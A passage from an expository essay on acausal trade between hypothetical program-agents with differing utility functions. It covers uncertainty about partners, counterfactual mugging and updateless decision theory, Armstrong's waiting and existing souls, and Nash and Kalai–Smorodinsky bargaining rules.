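| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | No reason to give | 0 |

If the cost is constant, each agent gives everything it can until q falls to the threshold of 0.1, then stops. If the cost starts at zero and rises, there is no threshold, because the first small favour costs almost nothing. Trade never quite stops as q falls, but it soon becomes negligible, since a tenfold fall in q reduces the gain a hundredfold. If the dependence is imperfect, q × r replaces q throughout.

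The double decrease comes from doubt rather than from having few partners. Suppose T's agent were certain of n partners and could help each at the same rising cost. It would give each partner one unit and gain n/2 in total, so losing half its partners would halve its gains. Its gains would fall more than proportionally only if some favours helped several partners at once, since these are worth more in a larger group.

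The Cobb–Douglas functions used earlier fall between the two columns. Suppose both agents are certain to be misplaced, in worlds of (2, 8) and (8, 2), and T's agent can give S's program any part of its world. T loses only about 0.19 units for each unit S gains from the first small transfer, if that transfer consists almost entirely of space. T's loss per unit of S's gain then rises, reaching a full unit for the last small transfer.

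| q × r | Time and space that T's agent gives up | T's expected gain over keeping everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 and 8.00 | 3.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 and 6.84 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 and 4.57 | 0.15 |
| 0.19 or less | Nothing | 0 |

Halving q × r from 1 to 0.5 reduces the gain by more than three quarters. But the option of giving less also makes some otherwise losing trades worthwhile. Exchanging whole worlds is worthwhile only if q × r exceeds 0.44, and at 0.3 it would leave T worse off by 0.82. An agent that gives away mostly space, of which it has plenty, can still expect a small gain at 0.3.

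How quickly the gains fall also depends on how quickly returns diminish. Treutlein works through an example with two equally common types, in which each agent divides its resources between the two sets of values and the types share the gains equally. In one version, the utility from each set of values is the square root of the resources spent on it. In another, it is the logarithm, so each doubling of resources adds the same amount of utility. These figures follow from his formulas, with 1,000 units of resources per agent in the logarithmic case.

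| Probability that another agent is of the other type | Square root: share given, gain | Logarithm: share given, gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50%, 41% | 50%, 80% |
| 25% | 10%, 5.4% | 25%, 22% |
| 10% | 1.2%, 0.6% | 10%, 5.9% |

The double decrease is clear in the square-root case, where at a probability of 10%, agents give each other only about 1% of their resources and gain almost nothing. Agents can gain more in the logarithmic case. An agent that gives up a tenth of its 1,000 units loses only about 1.5% of what it could achieve for itself, while the recipient gets about two-thirds of what all 1,000 units would have brought it. Treutlein links this case to Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", where cooperating at all matters far more to everyone than how they divide the proceeds.

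### Unusual agents

These calculations take q as given, but sceptics doubt that an agent could estimate it reasonably. In another post from his LessWrong series on acausal trade, Armstrong emphasises how little separated agents know about each other. At most, they have a statistical picture of the universe's initial conditions and of how often life evolves, and perhaps the results of some simulations, and nobody can correct their picture.

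Being unable to inspect each other is bad for unusual agents. Suppose an agent values one sequence of computations that hardly anyone would think of. It can't tell agents elsewhere that it exists, so they have no reason to do it favours. It may treat its own existence as evidence that such agents are more common than they seem, but only agents of the same kind have that evidence, and they have nothing different to offer it.

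An unusual agent also has less reason to help others. Armstrong imagines a human population in which everyone has the same utility function and one person gains complete control over how to pursue it. By coincidence, this person makes decisions in a way that is unconnected to how everyone else does. Agents elsewhere base their treatment of humanity on what they expect of typical humans, so the ruler can refuse to help them without losing anything. Humanity can't exploit this by deliberately choosing an odd ruler, because such a ruler would no longer be unlikely and agents elsewhere could allow for it.

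Armstrong concludes that there may be no acausal trade if every agent is unusual enough and wants something different enough. This is less of a problem for T and S as Fox defines them, because wanting more time or more space is about as simple as a goal can be, and many different projects would benefit from more of one or the other. T's agent could therefore expect to find agents that want its space, even without knowing exactly what they would build there.

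### Too many possible partners

One critic in the March 2026 discussion called it deeply misleading to illustrate acausal trade with two agents that model each other, because real traders would have no description of each other. The critic argued that there are far more possible agents than atoms in the visible universe, too many for even a superintelligence to model in detail. Those that care about any particular favour might make up 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the total or less, and half of them might respond by doing something that the giver hates. An agent that divided its computing power among possible agents in proportion could give each one less than one atom's worth of computation for one nanosecond.

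Another commenter compared this to an objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. The objection is that many other possible gods might punish that belief, and Pascal gives no reason to consider only one god. Likewise, each partner that wants T's agent to fill its world with gardens may be matched by another that wants the world kept empty.

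The number of possible partners is the less serious part of this objection, because T's agent can reason about whole classes, such as all agents that could use more space, instead of modelling each agent. Trade with a class that makes up a tiny share of the population is still possible if the population is vast, because the gain depends on how many members the class has in total. But if equal numbers of agents want opposite things, so that a garden is as likely to harm as to help those that might respond to it, their expected benefit is zero however many there are. They then have no reason to give anything in return.

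T's agent therefore needs some evidence about which goals are more common. It might reason that most large projects need room and few need emptiness, so another agent is more likely to want space than to want it left unused. This seems plausible, but it is a guess about agents that nobody has observed, and such guesses have less support the more specific the favour is.

### Who is really correlated with whom?

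Buhler (2025), in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, raises a different problem. He accepts in theory that people should practise evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), but doubts that it should change what they do. "Cause prio" in the title refers to how altruists choose which problems to work on. Buhler wrote the essay in 2023 and warns that it doesn't necessarily reflect his current views.

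Buhler mainly argues that links between decisions are extremely fragile. For their decisions to be linked, two agents must accept similar decision theories, process information in similar ways, and have seen compatible evidence about whether the link exists. He imagines Alice hearing the same fact on two days, presented differently each time. Her mood, or the status of the person who tells her, might lead her to different conclusions, and then even these two versions of Alice would no longer be linked.

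If the conditions are so demanding, most agents that meet them are probably near copies of Alice. Buhler compares them to animals that look and behave exactly alike, which usually share a common ancestor rather than having evolved the same form independently. Alice's near copies mostly share her values, so they have nothing different to offer her. A few linked agents would have other values, but small accidents of history would make those values practically impossible to predict. Alice would therefore be more likely to waste her efforts than to gain from trade.

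DiGiovanni (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. He thinks this scepticism applies to humans and early AIs, and probably to advanced superintelligences too.

In terms of the condition above, both men claim that r_T is much larger than r_S. If the populations are equal and c/b is 0.1, r_T would have to be more than ten times as large as r_S to make trade unprofitable. Neither gives a figure, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure one. Their claim is most convincing for people, whose values and habits of reasoning develop together. A designer can write an optimiser whose decision procedure is separate from its utility function, and can then replace T with S without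 changing anything else. If two designers happened to use the same procedure, their programs could be closely linked despite having different utility functions, but designers in separate universes can't arrange this.

### Partners with a common origin

In a more favourable case, several factions on Earth can't agree on what to do with the rest of the universe, so they divide it up instead of fighting over it. Each sends out probes carrying agents that serve its values. When the probes arrive, the agents turn the matter and energy of stars into computers, which they first use to work out how best to pursue their goals. They also use the computers to simulate the agents on the other probes.

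The expansion of space may by then have carried the probes so far apart that no new signal can pass between them. But old light from distant galaxies can still arrive, so the agents may know a good deal about the regions that the others have reached. Several might conclude that they would do better if they swapped places. Each agent trades if its simulations show, with high enough probability, that the others will do what it wants on condition that it trades.

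This removes most of the sceptics' difficulties if one faction values T and another values S. T's agent knows that the other faction launched a probe and which utility function the probe carries. It may also know from old light that the probe went to a time-rich region. Both factions may have used the same engineers and decision code, which would break the link between similar values and similar decisions that Buhler's argument relies on. If there is a 90% chance that S's probe survived (q = 0.9) and r is also 0.9, then q × r is 0.81, well above the 0.44 needed to exchange whole worlds in the Cobb–Douglas example.

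The person who proposed this case admitted that it is chosen to favour trade and offered it only to show that trade is possible. The factions also have a much simpler option because they share an origin. Before launch, they could inspect each other's code and write into it an agreement that misplaced probes will serve each other's values. This would be an ordinary contract, although nobody could enforce it later. The agents need acausal reasoning only if the factions failed to make such an agreement, perhaps because they didn't foresee which regions would suit whom.

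Most other potential partners with a recent common origin have less to offer. In the Everett picture, a branch that split from ours a minute ago almost certainly contains agents that decide as we do, but they want the same things and have the same resources. A branch that split before humans evolved may contain agents with different goals, but those agents are harder to predict. Universes with different physical laws might differ most in what they can produce, but we know least about who lives in them. q × r tends to be highest where there is least to exchange. The rival factions are an exception because they share almost everything but their goals.

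## Should an agent keep the bargain if its partner was never run?

In all the trades so far, the partner had some chance of existing. Fox's wording also fits a case where there is certainly no partner, because only one of the two agents runs, chosen at random. If T's agent runs, S's agent never does, so nobody can return a favour. Yet before anyone knows which agent will run, the trading policy is better for both T and S than never trading.

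### One draw, one agent

Suppose a draw starts either T's agent or S's agent and places it in either a time-rich or a space-rich world, with all four combinations equally likely. As before, a world yields 1 to the utility function it suits and 0.1 to the other.

| Agent that starts | World | Neither program trades: T, S | Both programs trade: T, S |
|---|---|---|---|
| T's agent | Time-rich | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
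| T's agent | Space-rich | 0.1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| S's agent | Time-rich | 0, 0.1 | 1, 0 |
| S's agent | Space-rich | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Average | | 0.275, 0.275 | 0.5, 0.5 |

If only T's program trades, T averages 0.25, and if only S's program trades, T averages 0.525. These averages are half those for two agents, so someone who chooses T's program before the draw faces the same Prisoner's Dilemma at half the scale. As with two agents, trading is the better choice when the dependence r is above 0.1.

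The two cases differ once a program is running. If there are two agents and T's is misplaced, it gives up 0.1 and can expect 0.5 from a partner that is sure to reciprocate, because there is an even chance that the partner is misplaced too. If there is only one agent and it is T's, it can tell from its own existence that S's agent never started. The probability q that the partner exists is then zero, so T would lose 0.1 by running S's program and get nothing in return. Even a proof that S's program would have handed over a time-rich world doesn't help, because S's program never had one.

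### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) poses this problem in another form. An honest and very reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. Omega now tells you that the coin landed tails and asks for the $100.

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

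0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950,

while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying just costs $100. You had no chance to bind yourself in advance, because you hadn't heard of the game until Omega reported the result. Nesov also rules out the reply that another branch of the universe gets the $10,000, by supposing that the coin lands tails in nearly all of them.

T's agent in a space-rich world is in the same position as the person asked to pay $100 after the coin lands tails. The $100 corresponds to the 0.1 the agent could still achieve for T, and the $10,000 to the 1 that T would have received if the draw had started S's agent in a time-rich world. S's program corresponds to Omega, since it would have given T that world only if T's program would do the same for S. The potential gain is ten times the loss, compared with a hundred times in Omega's offer. The bargain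 is also mutual, because S's agent faces the same demand if it starts in a time-rich world.

One reader of Nesov's puzzle tried to make payment seem natural with a story about a neighbour. A lottery has two tickets left at $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour buys one for you with his own money. It loses, and he asks you to repay him. Many people would feel that they owed him the $100. But the neighbour has spent money and you will meet him again, whereas S's agent has spent nothing and T's agent will never deal with it.

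### Keeping the policy that was best beforehand

An updateless agent pays Omega and runs S's program. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) calls a decision theory updateless if it selects a whole policy before taking any observations into account, an idea it credits to Wei Dai's updateless decision theory of 2009. An updateless agent still acts differently in different worlds based on what it observes, but it doesn't use those observations to reconsider which policy is best. T averages 0.5 if it trades and 0.275 if it doesn't, so T's misplaced agent hands over its world.

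A card game in *Embedded Agency* (2019) shows why such a policy can be useful even without an honest superbeing. Alice receives a High or a Low card, which she may show to the other player. She has a reason to show a low card, but if she always does, hiding a card reveals that it is high. An updateless Alice hides her card whether it is high or low. When it is low, she gives something up to benefit the Alice who would have held a high one.

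Agents that choose based on what they know will refuse. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that causal and evidential decision theorists both turn Omega down when it asks, although both would have seen the value of agreeing in advance. Evidential reasoning favoured trade with a partner in another universe, but it doesn't favour keeping the bargain here. T's agent can treat its own choice as excellent evidence of what S's agent would have done, but S's agent isn't running, so it does nothing for T.

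Demski separates two kinds of updateless reasoning in *Two Types of Updatelessness*. In some problems, the agent gains from it in its actual situation. In counterfactual mugging, the gains go to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes in, so whether the policy is better "on average" depends entirely on the probabilities the agent started with. T's bargain is of the second kind if only one agent runs. If both agents are real and the dependence is strong enough, a misplaced agent can expect to gain in its actual situation.

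One commenter on Demski's distinction replied that agents will become updateless anyway. An agent that hears today about tomorrow's coin toss would, if offered the chance, rewrite itself into one that pays, because doing so has positive expected value today. This is a good argument about future draws, but T's agent starts after its draw. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a forum essay, interprets the updateless answer as something like cooperation with one's past self, but T's agent has no past self.

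The demand becomes harder to accept when it is repeated. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski imagines that Omega returns every week and asks for another $100, citing the same coin toss each time. If paying was right in the first week, the same calculation makes it right every week after. Demski suspects that by the hundredth week many people would feel foolish for paying so much to benefit a world that never existed. T's agent would face the same repeated demand if it lent its world to S one day at a time and could take it back each morning.

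He explores, but doesn't quite endorse, a rule that an agent must eventually act on each fact it has learned. Under this rule, T's agent would give for a while and then reclaim its world. If S's program followed the same rule, T could expect only the first part of a time-rich world in the opposite case, which would make the bargain less valuable to both.

### How much must the agent ignore?

An agent might keep to the policy that was best before it saw its world, but take its own existence for granted. This is a natural way to think about T's program, because a program can't examine anything unless it is running. The table compares the policies for T according to which facts T's agent takes into account.

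| Facts taken into account | Both programs trade | Neither trades | Better for T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.275 | Trading |
| T's agent exists | 0.50 | 0.55 | Not trading |
| The world is space-rich | 0 | 0.05 | Not trading |
| Both | 0 | 0.10 | Not trading |

In the second row, T's agent has an even chance of being in either world. It gets 1 for T in a time-rich world under either policy, but in a space-rich world it gets 0.1 if it keeps the world and nothing if it trades. Only arrangements in which S's agent starts could make up for this loss, and T's agent has already excluded those, so it refuses the bargain even though it ignores what kind of world it is in.

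To accept, T's agent has to disregard both facts. Trade between two existing agents doesn't require this.

If T's agent doesn't know whether the draw starts one agent or both, the earlier threshold of 0.2 for an agent that already knows it is misplaced applies. If S's agent is certain to reciprocate, T's agent should hand over its world whenever there is more than a 20% chance that S's agent is also running. The hard case arises only when T's agent is fairly sure it is alone.

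### Waiting souls and existing souls

Armstrong's LessWrong series distinguishes two kinds of bargain. In the first, every utility function has a disembodied representative, a "waiting soul", that negotiates with the others before the universe begins. He compares this to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles for a society without knowing what place they will have in it. In the second, only "existing souls", the agents that actually come to exist, take part.

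Waiting souls could agree that every agent will maximise T + S. Armstrong objects that this would give a goal with almost no chance of having an agent as much influence as one that is certain to have one. If S's agent had a one-in-a-million chance of starting, T's agent would still have to give S every space-rich world. He prefers to weight each goal by the probability that its agent exists:

p_T × T + p_S × S.

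In the single draw, both probabilities are one half, so S gets the world if it is space-rich and T gets it if it is time-rich, whichever agent starts. Each agent therefore averages 0.5.

Existing souls count a utility function only if its own agent exists. They maximise

I_T × T + I_S × S,

where each I is 1 if that agent exists and 0 if it doesn't. When T's agent starts alone, I_S is zero, and T's agent keeps its world for the sake of 0.1. Armstrong concludes that if two agents can't both exist, whichever one does exist owes the other nothing. When both might exist, bargains among existing souls are subject to the double decrease that uncertainty causes, and bargains among waiting souls are not.

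Fox's example creates a difficulty for the second formula. T's agent trades by running S's program, which brings S's agent into existence. Taken literally, the formula would then set I_S to 1 and favour the handover, because 1 is more than 0.1. Armstrong's model avoids this because it settles who exists before anyone acts. To apply the model to Fox's example, we have to count only agents that the draw starts.

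Suppose agents keep the bargain they would have made before knowing which of them would exist. If none takes account of its own existence, and all share the same prior probabilities, they all maximise the same weighted sum of utilities. T's agent and S's agent would then act identically in identical worlds, despite their different goals. Armstrong warns at the start of his LessWrong series that acausal trade might then reduce to maximising one universal utility function. He leaves such bargains out of his simplest model and returns to them in later posts.

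With more goals, the bargain looks better before the draw and worse to the agent that has to carry it out. Suppose the draw starts one of 100 equally likely agents, each with a different goal, in one of 100 equally likely kinds of world. Each kind of world can yield either 1 for the goal it suits or 0.1 for any other. Before the draw, each goal can expect about 0.0011 without trade and 0.01, about nine times as much, if every agent serves whichever goal suits its world. But an agent that has started expects 0.109 for its own goal if it refuses and only 0.01 if it complies.

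### Insurance that arrives too late

In a later LessWrong post, Armstrong rejects pre-existence bargains by asking who would profit from them. In Newcomb's Problem, an agent that reasons only about causes ends up with less money, so it has a selfish reason to change how it decides. An agent that expects a counterfactual mugging has such a reason too. But an agent that first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails has no such reason. Armstrong thinks this agent has been lucky and should keep the benefit of its luck.

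Armstrong illustrates this by replacing the coin with a multiplication problem. Suppose Omega says it would have paid you if 17 × 19 were not 323, and asks for $100 because it is. You may be unsure of the answer for a moment. He thinks you should use that moment to check the multiplication, not to commit to paying.

Insurance against never existing "always arrives too late", in Armstrong's words, because an agent would have to arrange it before it existed. Once T's agent is running, a promise to S's agent can only make it worse off.

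This is a strong argument about what T's agent has reason to do if it chooses its policy after it starts running. It is weaker against Fox's proposal, which concerns a search for the LISP string with the highest expected T. If the search finishes before the draw, it can commit the agent to the bargain while the bargain still works as insurance. T's agent then trades because it is programmed to, and its code needn't include a step that checks whether the agent still gains.

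But the objection applies again if the draw also determines who writes the programs. Suppose a designer who wants T exists only in worlds where T's agent starts. This designer can already infer that S's agent will not run, so adding the trading rule would lower T from 0.55 to 0.50. The rule is worth including only if the designer chooses the program before the draw, or also ignores the evidence of their own existence.

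*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* similarly concludes that rewriting itself to keep the commitments it would now like to make gives an agent no reason to pay in a problem it was "born into". The essay also discusses other motives that could still apply, two of which are relevant to T's agent.

One option is for T's agent to care about worlds other than the actual one. It might give some weight w to what T would have received in the equally likely arrangement where S's agent started in a time-rich world. By handing over its own world, it then loses 0.1 and gains w, so it should trade if w exceeds 0.1. This makes the bargain part of what T values, but it assumes much more than that T counts real places the agent can't reach. The extra assumption isn't needed if every outcome of the draw really occurs in some world, because S's agent then exists. Armstrong agrees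 that the case then becomes ordinary acausal trade.

T's agent might also be unsure whether it is real, because S's agent in a time-rich world could be simulating T's program to predict it. If T's agent is such a simulation, its decision to trade gets T a whole time-rich world. It should hand over its apparent world if the probability of being simulated is above one in eleven, the point at which the expected gain (1/11 × 1) equals the expected loss (10/11 × 0.1). But S's agent has plenty of time and little memory, so it may be able to run only a rough simulation, which might decide differently from the real program. If S's agent uses a proof instead, there is no simulated agent, and this reason for trading no longer applies.

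### Trading with a counterfactual partner

Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested in 2015 that people already do something like this, and called it "counterfactual trade". Suppose Alice can help Bob. She imagines a situation in which a counterpart of Bob can instead help a counterpart of Alice. Alice helps Bob, and Bob's counterpart helps Alice's counterpart. The trade works if Alice cares about her counterpart, Bob's counterpart cares about the actual Bob, and each situation readily comes to mind in the other.

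Cotton-Barratt thought this could explain the rule that we should treat others as we would like to be treated. It might also explain why people feel weaker obligations to strangers, since it is easier to imagine changing places with a neighbour than with someone from a very different community. He speculated that if people traded with enough counterfactual partners, their interests might converge on a weighted average, which resembles the joint function of Armstrong's waiting souls. He presented this as rough notes and didn't claim that people actually hold these moral rules for this reason.

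One commenter asked what it means to reverse positions, since a slave owner in the early 19th-century United States could hardly find a realistic possible world in which he and his slave had changed places but remained recognisably themselves. Cotton-Barratt agreed that the idea was underspecified, but thought that the counterfactual positions needn't be exact mirror images. The objection has little force for T and S, because the draw defines the alternative, in which S's agent starts in a time-rich world.

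Another commenter objected that nobody can trade with a counterfactual partner, because it is imaginary. Cotton-Barratt replied that in a large multiverse the imagined partners may really exist, and picturing them is an easy way to reason about them. He added that if they don't exist, acting as if one were trading with them may still be a practical rule that leads to better results among real people who do the same. A supporter gave the example of helping a friend because the friend would have done the same for you. You benefit later if the real friend turns out to resemble the imagined one.

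Neither reply helps the agent of a solitary T. The first assumes a real partner, which the single draw rules out. The second depends on future dealings with others who follow the same rule, but T's agent makes only one decision and will never meet anyone. It could have a reason to trade only if it cared about what would have happened.

### Which probabilities should the program use?

The updateless answer depends on the prior, meaning the probabilities assigned before the draw. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* raised this issue early on by asking where the two probabilities of one half in Nesov's calculation come from. In the puzzle, Omega supplies them by saying the coin was fair, but nobody tells T's agent how likely S's agent was to start.

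Let s be the prior probability that the draw starts S's agent, with the two kinds of world still equally likely. If both programs trade, T expects 0.5, because it gets 1 in every time-rich world and nothing in any other. Without trade, T expects 0.55 × (1 − s). Trading is better for T if s is greater than 1/11, and better for S if s is less than 10/11, so both programs should accept the bargain only if neither agent is more than ten times as likely to start as the other.

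A common, very general prior favours short programs, halving the probability for each additional bit of length. If S's program were four bits longer than T's, it would be 16 times less likely to start, and T's program should refuse. Computers often use eight bits to store a single character, so the bargain could depend on a difference of half a character in LISP, or on the choice of LISP over another language. If two designers each used a language that made their own goal slightly easier to express, both might conclude that their own agent was much more likely to start, and neither program would trade.

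The prior must also cover other beings that might respond to the policy. A commenter on Nesov's puzzle invented "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If you could meet either one, paying Omega is the better policy only when the chance of meeting No-mega is below about a third. Defenders of paying reply that the puzzle puts Omega in front of you and provides no evidence of No-mega. But an agent that ignores its observations can't use Omega's arrival as a reason to dismiss No-mega, and has to rely on the probabilities it assigned them at the start.

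Demski's "Lizard World" makes the same point about learning. Suppose an agent's prior includes a 50% chance of ending up among lizards who richly reward agents for not being updateless. The agent will then refuse Omega on Earth, even when it can see there are no lizards. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, but a broad prior contains many such strange possibilities. *Embedded Agency* adds that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee all the situations that might arise.

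An agent could revise its prior without becoming fully responsive to evidence. A comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* explains that the original proposal for "open-minded" updatelessness allowed an agent to change its prior when it became aware of a new possibility or thought further about how to set priors. T's agent could then correct an arbitrary preference for LISP without treating its own existence as a reason to break the bargain. But S's program would have to anticipate these corrections, which would make T's behaviour harder to prove in advance.

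In a later proposal, *Geometric UDT*, Demski replaces the fixed prior with a negotiation between representatives, one for each hypothesis about the world. Each representative's fallback is what it would get if the agent updated on the evidence. The agent chooses the policy that maximises the product of the representatives' gains over their fallbacks, so it can't sacrifice one hypothesis entirely to benefit another. He calls the resulting weights a "fair" prior, in contrast to the "honest" prior that records what the agent believed.

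For the single draw, suppose one representative speaks for T in the case where T's agent starts, and another speaks for S in the case where S's agent starts. If each counts only what happens in its own case, trading lowers its score from 0.55 to 0.50, so they reach no agreement. But a utility function can also give weight to what happens under the other hypothesis, which makes it what Demski calls a "nosy neighbour". T's representative then adds the 0.50 that T would receive if S's agent started, so trading raises its score from 0.55 to 1.00. The same is true for S, so both accept. A fairer prior can protect each side from being ignored, but it can't create this bargain unless T and S already value what would have happened if the draw had gone the other way.

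## How much should each agent give, and to whom?

A trade can benefit both agents but benefit one more than the other. So far, T's and S's agents have mostly been equally likely to be misplaced, so a full swap gave both the same gain. Now suppose that both agents exist but time-rich worlds are twice as common as space-rich ones. T's agent is then misplaced a third of the time and S's agent two thirds of the time. A world still yields 1 to the function it suits and 0.1 to the other.

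Without trade, T averages 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.1 = 0.70, and S averages 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.1 = 0.40. If every misplaced agent gives its whole world away, T averages 1.33 and S averages 0.67. T gains 0.63 and S gains only 0.27, although S's agent gives its world away twice as often.

S still does better than it would without trade, but its agent could try to improve the terms by holding something back. Let a be the share of a misplaced world that T's agent gives, and b the share that S's agent gives. The gains are then

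T: 0.667b − 0.033a

S: 0.333a − 0.067b.

Both are positive for a wide range of shares, so the agents need a rule for choosing among them.

### Rules for dividing the gains

The best-known rule, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, is to choose the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without a deal. For the full swap, the product is 0.63 × 0.27, or about 0.17. If S's agent kept half of its misplaced world, S would gain another 0.03 but T would lose 0.33, and the product would fall to 0.09. No other division gives a higher product than the full swap, so Nash's rule selects it.

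Under an equal-gains rule, T's agent still gives its whole misplaced world, but S's agent gives only half of its own, and each function gains 0.30.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a third rule in 1975, under which each party gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain. T would gain 0.70 if both worlds always served T, and S would gain 0.40 if they always served S. Under this rule, each gets about 70% of its maximum.

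| Rule | T's agent gives | S's agent gives | T gains | S gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 100% | 100% | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 100% | 79% | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Equal gains | 100% | 50% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Equal gains, with S's numbers multiplied by ten | 40% | 100% | 0.65 | 0.07 |

The last row shows that the equal-gains rule depends on the scale of each utility function, which is arbitrary. Multiplying all of S's utilities by ten changes none of its rankings of outcomes and gambles, so S's agent would behave exactly as before. But its gains now look ten times as large, so under the rule it keeps only 0.07 in the original units. Nash's rule still selects the full swap, because the change multiplies every product by ten and leaves the largest one the same. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is also unaffected, because it uses only fractions.

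Treutlein argues that splitting gains equally makes sense only if the parties have a common currency, such as money, that is worth the same to each, which T and S lack. He also prefers Nash's rule to Kalai and Smorodinsky's, partly because of how they treat agents with the same goal. Suppose three agents divide one unit of surplus, and two of them have the same utility function. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives that function half of the surplus, as if it had only one agent, while Nash's rule gives it two thirds. Treutlein thinks Nash's result is better, though it would also reward a designer for starting many copies of the same agent.

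### Efficient partners use the same weights

A deal is Pareto optimal if no alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. Treutlein proves that, with additive utility, the parties reach such a deal if they all maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions, with a positive weight on each. If the limits on what each party can produce form smooth curves, the deal is not Pareto optimal whenever the parties use different weights.

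If the agents use different weights, further gains are possible, just as they are in ordinary trade when marginal rates of substitution differ. T's agent could produce a little less for S, and S's agent could make up the difference at a smaller loss to T.

In the balanced worlds of (5, 5), with the Cobb–Douglas functions used earlier, each agent gets 5.00 alone and 6.06 if both maximise T + S. If each agent instead counts its own function twice as heavily as the other's, both get only 5.35. This disagreement loses them two thirds of the gain from trade, even though each still makes concessions.

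In the unequal example, the agents have much more room for error. Time-rich worlds go to T and space-rich worlds go to S under any weights that differ by less than a factor of ten. Treutlein expects such tolerance wherever the frontier of possible outcomes has a kink. The kink here exists because each type of world is ten times better for one function than for the other.

His theorem doesn't determine the weights. Caspar Oesterheld suggested choosing them so that all the functions vary equally across the possible outcomes. Treutlein objects that this can leave a party worse off than no deal. In his example, two players each get 0 if they pursue their own goals. Equalising the variance selects an outcome that gives one of them 3 and the other −1, so the second player has no reason to take part.

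Nash's rule supplies weights that avoid this problem. The outcome it chooses also maximises a weighted sum of the parties' functions, where each function's weight is one divided by that party's gain. In the unequal example, S's weight is therefore about 2.4 times T's. Multiplying S by ten would divide its weight by ten and leave the decision unchanged.

### Choosing a rule without talking

T's and S's agents can't talk to each other, so they have to choose the same rule independently. If each uses the equal-gains rule but T's agent has multiplied S's numbers by ten, T's agent gives 40% of its misplaced world and S's agent gives 50%. T then gains 0.32 and S gains 0.10, and both would have gained more from a full swap.

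Reading each other's code doesn't settle how much each agent should give because, as Tennenholtz's theorem showed, programs can make many different deals an equilibrium. If T's agent gives its whole misplaced world, S's agent can give any share from just over 5% to 100%, and both gain. If S's agent gives everything, T's agent can give any share above 20%. Two programs that never trade are also in equilibrium, because replacing only one of them can't produce a trade.

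The agents therefore need a Schelling point, or focal point, an option that stands out enough for people to choose it without consulting each other. Treutlein thinks Nash's solution is a plausible one. It's simple to state, and several sets of reasonable conditions lead to it. One set requires that the result be efficient, treat the parties alike, not depend on how their utilities are scaled, and stay the same if options the parties would have rejected anyway become unavailable.

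Nash's solution also emerges from a model in which two parties take turns making offers, with a small chance at each step that the talks will break down. As that chance shrinks, the predicted deal approaches Nash's solution. T's and S's agents never exchange offers, so this is only indirect support. Treutlein hopes that bargaining without contact would have similar results.

He also found more than ten times as many academic papers about Nash's solution as about Kalai and Smorodinsky's, but acknowledges that Nash's fame and earlier publication may explain some of the difference. A rule's popularity on Earth is weak evidence about what programs in other universes would choose. Independence from scale is a better argument, because two agents with no common unit can't apply an equal-gains rule consistently. This argument rules out equal gains, but not Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule.

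Treutlein infers that others will look for plausible conditions and find the same ones. He calls this a judgement of psychological plausibility and doesn't derive it from an equilibrium. His result on dependency equilibria allows Nash's solution, but it also allows every other definite plan that benefits everyone.

Agents may also be tempted to choose whichever rule favours them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay on cooperation heuristics calls this "superrationalizing", which means following a different rule from the one you think you follow. Suppose S's agent adopts equal gains because S does best under it. Its actual rule is "use whatever favours my side", and if T's agent reasons the same way, it will choose Nash's rule. S's agent can expect agreement only if its reasons for choosing a rule would be equally good reasons for T's agent.

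Agents that agree on an outcome may still fail to produce it if there are several ways to do so. In one of Treutlein's examples, two players can each transfer utility between themselves one to one, and both aim for an outcome where each gets a total of 1. If one divides its contribution evenly while the other favours itself too heavily, the first can end up worse off than without cooperation. He proves that this can't happen if the frontier of joint outcomes is strictly curved. The full swap also avoids the problem, because the agents can carry it out in only one way.

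### What would have happened without the deal?

Every rule in the table measures gains from a baseline. For T and S, the baseline has been what each agent gets if both pursue their own functions. In real bargains, the baseline is often less obvious.

*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015), a philosophical essay on exchanges between people with different moral views, discusses the problem of establishing trust. In its example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about poverty. She gives 1% of her income to fight poverty in return for his becoming a vegetarian. Each has to trust that the other will keep the agreement. They also need "counterfactual trust", meaning confidence that the other wouldn't have done the same thing anyway. If Paul was about to give up meat anyway, Victoria gets nothing for her money. Even Paul may not know what he would have done without the trade.

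Suppose S's agent always leaves a quarter of a time-rich world to T, perhaps because S has no use for that time. T's baseline is then 0.87 instead of 0.70, and the full swap adds only 0.47. T's agent would give too much if it credited S's agent with the whole 0.63.

Programs may handle this better than people do. Like PrudentBot, T's program can check what S's program does with a partner that never trades, and count only what S's program offers beyond that. Without S's code, T's program would have to estimate this baseline from S's goals, which is less reliable.

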